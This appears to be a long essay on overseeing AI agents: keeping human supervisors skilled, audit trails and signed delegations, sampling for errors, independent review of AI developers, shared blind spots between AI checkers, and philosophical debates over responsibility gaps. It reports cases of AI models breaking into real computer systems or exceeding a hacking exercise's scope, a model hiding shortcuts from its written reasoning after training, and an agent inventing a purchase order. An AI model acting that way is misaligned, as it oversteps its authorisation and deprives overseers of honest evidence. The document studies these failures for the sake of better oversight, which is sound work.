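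But that accountant probably learned the rules by reconciling accounts. If an agent does the reconciling, the next accountant will have to learn the rules some other way.

The experiments give only hints about whether this is possible. The two programmers who questioned the chatbot about its code scored 86%, well above the average of the group that worked without AI, so writing the code yourself may not be essential. The pilots, however, had supervised navigation computers for thousands of hours, and most still made serious mistakes without one. If supervision didn't maintain a skill they already had, it is unlikely to be enough to teach that skill to someone who never had it.

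People have adapted to new technology before by learning whatever skills it required. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that this adaptation depended on the way people acquire skills staying intact. A clerk who stopped adding up columns still learned the next job by doing it. AI agents can also help with the next job, including writing specifications and tests, so people may skip the practice of doing that job too.

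The loss of skill would matter less if nobody ever had to take over. Anthropic's automated check already stops many more dangerous commands than people do, and a firm could reasonably decide to rely on software and let some human skills go. But it could not then also name the bookkeeper as its safeguard against fraud, because her approval is a useful check only if the firm keeps her good at the job.

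### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practice navigation and fault diagnosis more often, and cite evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain such skills.

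Their results show that the type of practice matters. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general ways of solving problems. The bookkeeper would likewise gain little from practising on the same kind of fake invoice every month.

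Rotation between assisted and unassisted work has weaker support. The Polish centres rotated without planning to, because the software was on some days and off others. Doctors performed 648 of the 1,382 later colonoscopies without it, and their unassisted results still fell. In Norway, doctors used AI for a whole phase without rotating and showed no significant decline. Neither study was designed to compare schedules, and the Polish decline may have had other causes, but neither result suggests that alternating days protects a skill. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for rotation on research into monitoring, boredom and distraction, which is better evidence that rotation keeps people alert than that it preserves their skills.

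Another idea is to make people stop and think. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting users decide when to see the AI's answer, or asking them at important moments what evidence would change their minds. They cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues that found that forcing people to think can reduce overreliance on AI. That supports using pauses to improve today's decision, but doesn't show that people keep more skill over the following year. The logic-puzzle experiment suggests that small obstacles at least change behaviour, because participants asked for AI more often when the obstacles were smaller.

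Shen and Tamkin's table suggests a rule that is easy to adopt, which is that trainees may use AI but must be able to explain what it produced. An experiment that randomly assigned trainees to follow this rule would test it much better than groups of two or three people who chose it for themselves.

Telling trainees to work without AI may not be enough. In one of Shen and Tamkin's preliminary trials, 35% of the people asked to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings in the next trial, about 25% still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

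Supervised exams can at least reveal who has learned. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one uses it to practise and the other to avoid practising. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website that doesn't enforce limits on AI, and linked them to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who practise alongside AI and excluding those who let it replace practice. These are elite competitors, though, and exams can identify people who haven't learned but don't teach them.

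A firm could also have trainees learn the work before they supervise it. Every doctor in the Norwegian trial had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies, and the less experienced ones showed no sign of losing skill after using AI. This doesn't prove that learning the work first protects skill, because the trial had no doctors who started with AI. It is still a sensible precaution to have a trainee bookkeeper, for example, pay a few hundred invoices by hand before taking charge of the agent.

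The trainee would be slower than the agent, and might leave for another firm once trained. The cost of training doesn't disappear as the agent improves. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people step in so rarely that their ordinary work no longer teaches them how. An owner who bought the agent to save money on bookkeeping may be reluctant to pay for this training.

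## Records and audits after the fact

An owner who won't pay for training may plan to check the agent's work afterwards instead, but that requires a sufficiently detailed record. Suppose the bookkeeper discovers in March that the agent paid a fraudster £1,800 in January. The bank statement shows the amount, date and account number, but not whose settings the agent was running under, whether her rule about changed bank accounts was in force that day, or whether the agent had seen the email announcing the supplier's "new" account.

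### What the record has to contain

An audit trail for an AI agent has to show who authorised the agent, within what limits, what it did and in what order. Ordinary software logs mostly cover the actions, and often record them under the account the agent was using. If that account belongs to a bookkeeper, a payment by the agent looks the same as one she made herself.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, propose *agent identifiers* to remove this confusion. An identifier accompanies the agent's actions, so the bank or website receiving them can see that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. It can also link to details such as the model inside the agent and the organisation that deployed it.

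An identifier doesn't show that the agent had permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing this with a signed delegation, built on the protocols that let people log in to one website with their account from another. The bookkeeper's software would issue a short digital document that names her and the agent and lists what the agent may do on her behalf. She would sign it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone could use the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from her key and that nobody had altered the document since. The bank could refuse a payment outside the limits, and an auditor in March could check which limits applied in January.

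The signature proves only that someone used the signer's key. If the software company wrote the limits and the signer clicked "accept" to reach the next screen, the audit trail will still show her as the person who authorised them. When one agent passes work to another, the handover needs its own signed delegation, with limits no wider than those in the one before, or an auditor will be unable to trace the authorisation through that handover.

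The activity log records what the agent read, which tools it used, what they returned and when. A log of results alone would not have revealed the duplicated fruit-fly data. But the detailed log also contains customers' complaints and suppliers' bank details, so the firm has to protect it and decide how long to keep it, subject to any legal requirements to keep logs.

Who holds the log also matters, because a software company that might have to repay the £1,800 has a reason to delete entries.

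### From a record to a cause

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a record that nobody can edit without being noticed and a method for using it to work out who caused a bad outcome. They intend both for factories and warehouses, where one AI system may command many machines from different makers, but the method also works for payments.

Suppose the firm uses three agents. A matching agent compares invoices with orders, a paying agent sends the money, and a checking agent must stop any payment to a recently changed account. In each message, the agent sending it gives its name, the earlier messages it is acting on and the message's intended effect, then signs it. At regular intervals, the software computes a short code from all the messages so far and gives copies of the code to everyone with a stake in the matter. Changing or deleting an old message would change the code, so anyone with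 a copy could tell.

After the fraud, someone states the bad outcome as a condition that software can test, such as "money reached an account that the supplier never used". Audita collects every message that led to the outcome and discards commands that had no effect, such as a duplicate payment that the bank rejected. Then it replays the events without a given message and looks for the smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the outcome.

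Each cause gets a grade of 1 / (|X| + |W|), where X is the set of messages removed and W is the set of other events that the software must hold fixed for the test to work. If removing one command prevents the payment without anything else being held fixed, that command's grade is 1. If two agents each sent a command that was enough by itself, only removing both prevents the payment, so each gets ½. A failure to send a message can also count as a cause. If the checking agent should have sent a stop and didn't, its omission and the paying agent's command each get a grade of 1. The grades are therefore not shares of blame and need not add up to 1.

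Du and Chen then ask whether each party broke a duty that someone had registered beforehand. They call a party culpable only if it broke such a duty and helped cause the outcome. "Culpable" here means less than ordinary blame, since it can apply to software. The paying agent would be involved but not culpable because it followed a valid instruction, while the checking agent would be both involved and culpable.

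In one test, teams of language-model agents solved school mathematics problems, some with planted faults. Du and Chen measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones. Audita's error was 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the best competing method and 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. In at least 95% of the failures, an agent that made a mistake and another that should have caught it both caused the failure, so naming one culprit left out the other.

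Du and Chen modelled simulated robot accidents on 42 public accident records. In the 300 simulations where nobody was at fault, Audita blamed nobody, while the language-model judges blamed someone every time, although their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". A firm that asks a chatbot to read the log and say whose fault an accident was may therefore get a culprit even when there isn't one.

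The "correct" grades used to score Audita came from the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses, so the scores are weaker evidence for anyone who rejects that theory. The method also needs to rerun events exactly. Commercial AI services usually don't allow this, so there it can offer only statistical evidence. Most firms today have ordinary logs that can't be rerun. On 184 such logs, a cut-down version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41–51% for the language-model judges. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita failed to detect some of the responsibility but did not assign it to any innocent party.

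Findings of culpability depend heavily on the duties, and so on whoever wrote them. When Du and Chen kept the causes the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding flipped in 69.8% of cases. If the architect had never forbidden creating orders, for example, Audita would report that the agent that made up a purchase order to pay an invoice caused the payment but broke no duty. That report would be accurate, but the firm would still have to ask why nobody had written the rule.

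### An internal audit, stage by stage

Most audits start without a known disaster. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out five stages for a company's own auditors: scoping, mapping, collecting artifacts, testing and reflection. They designed the process for systems that haven't launched yet, but the online shop whose agent refunded a ten-week-old jacket could apply the same stages to a few months of logs.

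In *scoping*, the auditors decide what the agent is for and whom it could harm. The owner is thinking about refunds the shop shouldn't have paid. An auditor would add the customers the agent wrongly turned away, who are harder to notice because they may shop elsewhere.

*Mapping* means finding out who built, configured and runs each part. At the shop, the auditors would learn that the manager and the technician had never seen each other's work, which largely explains the jacket refund.

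Next, the auditors *collect artifacts*: the instruction, the returns policy, the permission settings, the logs, and whatever the developer has published about the model and its data. A missing document is also a finding. For example, if nobody can produce the instruction that was in force in May, the shop can't explain what the agent did that month.

They *test* the agent only after these steps. They give it ordinary complaints and some designed to trip it up, such as one from a customer who invents an injury, and rank the failures by how likely and how serious they are. In *reflection*, they compare the results with what the shop had said it would accept. The shop then decides whether to fix, restrict or withdraw the agent, and writes down who will do this and by when.

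The order of the steps protects against a common mistake. A shop that went straight to testing would probably test refunds, because refunds had caused the trouble, and never look at the customers turned away. Internal auditors can see code and documents that outsiders can't, but the company whose product they may have to criticise also pays their salaries, which is one reason to want outside auditors as well.

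### Systems, incidents and claims

The shop's audit covers how a system behaves in general. An audit can also start from a single incident and work backwards, or check whether a developer's claims about its product are true.

Anthropic audited several incidents in 2026 after its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, and Anthropic found three. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, and found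 a fourth incident in it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first search had gone wrong because the transcripts collected for it left out some relevant ones. The gap came to light when the company had to hand its records to an outside auditor, which is a good argument for having one.

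In another case, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its own testing that the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. It reported the incident in August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. The 21% figure is not an estimate of how often customers will encounter such behaviour, because the task was hacking and the usual safeguards were off. An auditor would have to sample ordinary use to estimate that rate.

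### How many cases to check

Suppose an agent gets a proportion *p* of its cases wrong. A randomly chosen case is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such cases are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So the chance that a check of *n* cases finds at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, checking 100 cases gives a 63% chance of finding an error, and checking 299 gives a 95% chance.

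| True error rate | 20 cases | 100 cases | 500 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 39% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, if an auditor checks *n* cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. For example, finding no errors in 100 cases is compatible with an error rate of about 3%.

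A pilot in Utah uses several of these sample sizes in turn. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using an AI system there to write first prescriptions for acne. Physicians review its work in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), which ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes in detail. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions every day. After that, a physician reviews a sample once a week.

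The physician therefore starts as an approver and becomes an auditor. If the system makes a mistake in 1% of cases, the physician has a 63% chance of seeing at least one mistake in the first stage, before any harm is done, and a 99% chance in the second, after the patient already has the prescription. A dangerous mistake that happens once in a thousand cases has only a 45% chance of being found among all 600 patients in the two stages.

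The third stage depends on how many prescriptions the physician reviews. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week and the physician reviews 20. At a 1% error rate, each weekly review has an 18% chance of finding a mistake. It would take fifteen weeks for the chance of finding at least one to reach 95%, and by then about thirty patients would have received a wrong prescription. An earlier Utah pilot, for renewing prescriptions, used similar steps. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. It makes sense to count each class separately because a good average can hide one class that the system handles badly.

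This schedule may be enough for acne, since Nolla's system can choose only from approved topical treatments and doesn't take severe cases. It would be far from enough for a drug where one mistake in a thousand kills someone. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and the company states that the relief from state rules is not an endorsement.

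Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. If that holds in Utah, physicians may disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions and 20 of the next 500. The reviews will probably find some disagreements, and it will be hard to decide what they mean. A disagreement might reflect only a physician's preference for a different cream, or it might reveal an error, such as prescribing a cream that is unsafe in pregnancy. Unless someone has decided beforehand how many errors of each kind should stop the pilot, it will be tempting to explain each one away.

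The formula also assumes that the auditor chooses cases at random, the error rate stays the same, and the reviewer recognises every error. Real audits often break these assumptions. If the developer replaces the model in week ten, the checks from the first nine weeks apply only to the old model. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the chance of finding at least one in 299 cases falls from 95% to 78%, and the auditor needs 598 cases to bring it back to 95%. The mammogram experiment suggests that half is a realistic guess for a physician who sees the system's prescription first.

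An auditor can find more errors by checking the records most likely to contain them, such as invoices with new bank details. That is a good way to find fraud, but it gives no estimate of the overall error rate.

### When the evidence never reaches the auditor

Employers in New York City that use automated tools to choose among job candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's *impact ratio* is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

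The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The 373 employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law, and outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. Not publishing can also be safer, because an employer that publishes a poor ratio risks being sued for discrimination.

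The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance, where the agency had found one. A law of this kind needs a public list of who uses such tools, or an inspector who can demand to see the tools.

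Training can also remove evidence from a model's written reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and auditors read it for signs of cheating. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

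An auditor who read only the reasoning would have reported a great improvement. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. People can also stop writing things down once their notes get them into trouble. So auditors should compare a model's account of its work with a record the model doesn't write, such as the bank's list of payments. Developers should also avoid training a model on evidence they later use to check it.

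### METR and Anthropic's risk report

A developer's claim about safety is harder to audit than a hiring tool because no single number can confirm or refute it. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models was low. It divides its argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, into eight claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, and that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

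In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report and did not test the models or inspect Anthropic's systems for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and its comments did not change any of the conclusions.

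METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. It reached that view mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The conclusion may therefore not hold next year, since limited capability stops being reassuring as models improve, whereas good safeguards might still work on a stronger model.

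In its review, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" in the models, and was not confident that the methods used would have revealed a higher risk. Some examples in the internal version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which readers of the public report could not have known.

METR had split its verdict in the same way in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and its wording. It agreed with the claim, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. An auditor has to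 separate whether a conclusion is probably true from whether the developer has shown it, especially since press releases tend to include the first finding.

### Access and independence

Anthropic has since let METR see much more. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that Anthropic has no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis.

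The first results came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

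So METR knew more in November than in October, but the public could check less of its reasoning. Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing its methods could speed up the race that worries METR. METR reduced the problem by listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take more on trust than before, so METR's independence matters more.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority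 it has.

METR's published reviews are some evidence against the charge of softness, because a captured auditor would be unlikely to write "far from adequate." They don't resolve the concern about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. But unlike a bank, Anthropic can remove these evaluators after a bad report unless a law or a binding contract prevents it.

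Auditors also depend on employees to tell them where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile this help can be. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

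The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts may be partly right. A company has to control who sends out its secrets, even to an evaluator it works with. Korbak says the complaint was about how the researchers communicated, which fits a real breach of policy but also fits a company using a confidentiality rule against people whose disclosures it disliked. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people who worked on something else, none of which is public.

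Whoever is right, an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs will hesitate to answer an evaluator's question, even one the policy allows. Companies could reduce the doubt by agreeing in writing, before an audit starts, which staff may discuss what with the auditor and through which channel. Employees who kept to that agreement could then point to it if questioned.

### When models audit models

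Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic, a job that would take about 75 people a full year at one minute per transcript. Anthropic's risk report also includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of Claude. Models will do a growing share of this work because nothing else is fast enough, so it is important to know whether their mistakes are independent of the mistakes they are looking for.

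Standards bodies use rough proxies for a human auditor's independence, such as working for a separate organisation with a separate budget. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that these proxies no longer work when the auditor and the audited organisation use similar models. Independence is a measurable relation between the system that does the work and the one that checks it.

Let *b* be the chance that the first system makes an error on a given case, and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. If both vary from case to case, the share of errors that get past both is

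P(escape) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The first part is the average error rate multiplied by the average miss rate, which is what people usually mean when they say two checks are better than one. The covariance is positive when both systems tend to fail on the same cases.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 invoices, 100 are difficult. The paying agent gets half of the difficult ones wrong and all the others right, so it makes 50 errors. To test the checking model, the firm plants errors at random among all the invoices. The checker misses 10% of those on easy invoices and 80% of those on difficult ones, or 17% overall. At that rate, the firm would expect 8 or 9 of the agent's 50 errors to get through, but 40 do, because all the agent's errors are on difficult invoices. Ghanem calls the ratio of actual to expected missed errors, here 4.7, the *coincident-failure ratio*. A ratio of 1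 would mean that the two systems fail independently.

Buying the checker from another company may not help much. Different developers train their models on much of the same public text and code, so their models may learn the same blind spots. Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. People have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ghanem notes that nobody has yet measured shared failure across models that write, defend and attack software, so the claim remains a hypothesis for that combination.

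A person who reads the checking model's verdict first isn't an independent check either, because of automation bias. Ordinary software often does better within its narrow field, because it doesn't learn what a normal invoice looks like from the same examples as the agent. A short program that compares each account number with the one the firm paid last time would flag the fraudster's "new" account, however convincing the email was.

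Ghanem leaves three things to people: deciding what the system should do, answering for the result, and stopping the system when its own checks may have failed. A model can check every refund against the shop's returns policy. If the policy is unfair to customers, the model will still pass all of them, and only someone with authority to change the policy can fix that.

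## The argument that no one is responsible, and the replies to it

In Ghanem's account, people still answer for the result. Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do, because nobody has the control and knowledge that blame requires.

### Matthias's argument

Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
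2. Some machines change their own rules of behaviour while people are using them.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator of such a machine can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. So if its learned behaviour does harm, it is unfair to hold either of them responsible.
5. Nobody else had more control than they did, so no one is responsible.

Matthias adds that society can't give up these machines, because no simpler machine can do their work. Society therefore has to live with the gap or find new ways to deal with it.

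The main example is a second Mars vehicle. People can still control this one from Earth, but it also finds its own way around obstacles. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to judge the ground ahead. It then drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was suitable, since similar ground usually looks similar, that it was correctly written, and that the vehicle was acting on experience it had gathered on Mars.

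Matthias thinks programmers have given up control in stages. Someone who writes an ordinary program decides every line, and so is responsible for every error. The author of an expert system can still read and correct its rules, but no longer decides the order in which the program applies them. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it from outside. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, may continue after the product is sold. Mistakes are then part of how the product works, and it may no longer behave as it did when tested. In genetic programming, software writes the program. An agent may act where its maker can't see it, so the maker learns of a fault too late to step in.

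The language models inside today's agents usually stop learning before customers get them, so step 2 fits them less well than it fits the Mars vehicle. Step 3 still fits, since the bookkeeper's agent made up a purchase order without being retrained.

One remedy is to have an expert check the machine's decisions. Matthias replies that if every such machine could have an expert supervisor, nobody would need the machine. His example is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for rural areas without a senior pathologist. His argument holds for that program but not for all machines, since one pathologist could check the doubtful images from twenty clinics. But tired reviewers approve most of what they see, so a supervisor may not have enough control to deserve the blame either.

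The replies to Matthias mostly concern a point he makes in a footnote. A lift manufacturer may know that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He considers this knowledge useless for settling responsibility because it doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't make a mistake.

### Weapons that choose their targets

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime, so Sparrow asks who could answer for it.

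The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. A weapon that really makes its own choices will also make some its programmer could not predict. Sparrow compares blaming the programmer to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer sent the aircraft, and armies do hold officers responsible for weapons that sometimes miss. But Sparrow thinks this becomes less fair the more the weapon chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine whom it attacks. He argues that the machine can't be responsible because nothing can be responsible unless someone could punish it, and a machine can't suffer.

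Sparrow also holds that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so armies should not use such weapons. Matthias thought society had no choice about using learning machines, but Sparrow asks it to refuse some of them.

The step about the officer is the weakest. An officer who orders an artillery barrage near a village doesn't know where each shell will land, and Sparrow accepts that this officer is responsible for the deaths. The decision to use a weapon that selects its own targets is much the same, because the officer still knows the order might kill the wrong people and gives it anyway. Elke Schwarz likewise holds that responsibility in war remains human in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026).

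### Four different gaps

Matthias and Sparrow wrote about blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that AI can also leave people without an explanation, or without anyone trying to prevent harm.

| Gap | What is missing | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The system is hard to predict and control, so each person has a genuine excuse | An avoidable crash of a partly automated car that no one person could have predicted or prevented |
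| Moral accountability | One person's explanation to another | The system is opaque even to the person using it | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An official's explanation to a public forum | Discretion passes to technical staff, often at private companies, whose work is harder to examine | A government bases decisions on a company's AI system |
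| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | Designers and users are unaware of the duty, or unable or unwilling to fulfil it | Engineers or managers look only at the technical benefits |

The car example involves a driver, a carmaker, a supplier of digital systems, a machine-learning company, thousands of other drivers whose trips supplied the data, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Bureaucracies produced similar gaps in responsibility long before machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to escape blame will take less care, that victims will find it harder to get compensation, and that the public will look for a scapegoat.

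Closing one gap can leave the others open. If a bank's software explained each loan decision, its staff could pass the reasons on to customers, but there might still be nobody to blame for a bad decision. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes interviews by Christine Lee and colleagues with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. In some jobs the AI system made the decision and the worker had to explain it to the customer. One finance worker said the system "kind of leaves us in the dark." This gap in moral accountability occurs even when nothing has gone wrong.

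### Answering for the choice to deploy

The most direct reply to Matthias is that using an unpredictable machine is a choice. A café owner who leaves chicken out overnight can't say which customer will fall ill, but she knows that somebody may, and she could have put it in the fridge. She has enough control and knowledge to be blamed. Step 3 of Matthias's argument shows only that nobody can predict the particular harm. To reach step 4, he would need to show that nobody could have foreseen harm of that kind, but the lift manufacturer's 97% is such foresight.

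Johannes Himmelreich also argues against Sparrow, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), that commanders do control whether an autonomous weapon does unjustified harm. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* traces ethical failures of AI to human design choices and accountability arrangements, even where opacity makes it hard to say who is responsible. SmarterArticles reports that in September 2026, 72% of a panel of 29 experts agreed that responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, a panel member, described the failure as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged."

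Matthias anticipated part of this. He concedes that the lift manufacturer might answer for selling such lifts if the manual didn't describe their dangers properly, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer kind to sell. For the cancer program, he says society as a whole accepts the risk because it expects the benefits to be greater.

That last answer has some force. Suppose the shop's manager tests the agent for months, sets sensible limits and tells staff how to stop it, and it still cheats one customer. The manager took a reasonable risk, so neither the manager nor anyone else is culpable. But most people would call this an accident, which is how Matthias treats the loss of the first Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. His argument needs a reason why accidents involving learning machines should trouble anyone more than other accidents. The best one is that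 some machine actions would be wrongs if a person did them. People look for a culprit when a machine picks out surrendering soldiers and bombs them, as they wouldn't if the wind had blown a shell off course.

The deployment reply also works only for people who knew the risk, or should have, and who were free to refuse it. Contracts tend to omit those conditions. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service for AI agents treat an agent's actions as an extension of what the user intended. Under these terms, the user owns the output and answers for it, however much of the work the agent did alone. An engineer whose employer requires the tool, and who hasn't been told how often it fails, has accepted those terms without the knowledge or freedom that would justify them. The study proposes recording separately who started an action, who approved the plan,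 who carried out the change and who put it into use.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that if nobody has enough control over military robots to be held responsible for what they do, someone could volunteer to take responsibility. They accept Sparrow's demand that someone be responsible for everything done in a war, and suggest that a person of high enough rank could sign a "blank check" for the robots' actions. The prestige of the office would be the reward for taking on the risk.

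People already make commitments like this. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the money if the friend doesn't pay, even though they have no control over the friend's spending. A general who had signed for the weapons would have to explain the bombing and might lose their position. They would also have a strong reason to ask for more tests before signing.

But a signature can't make anyone culpable. The guarantor owes the money without having done anything wrong, and the general who signed in good faith is answerable in the same way. Relatives of the dead soldiers would have someone to question and perhaps to punish, but that person would not have done what they were angry about. So the proposal can close the accountability gaps but not the culpability gap.

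It also depends on who signs. A general can refuse, or ground the aircraft. According to SmarterArticles, management guidance now commonly recommends naming a human who is accountable for each agent, and a firm that wants to follow this with little effort will name a junior employee who has no such power. Thompson's proposal is better in this respect because it names people to oversee how an organisation is set up, which is a duty they can carry out.

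An organisation can also accept the responsibility that isn't assigned to anyone else. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes calculating each party's share of responsibility from records of what the agent did. End users get a negligible share unless they authorised the action or had been told about the risk, and an institution takes whatever is left. Someone has to agree to this rule before the agent starts, because the calculation doesn't determine who deserves the remaining share.

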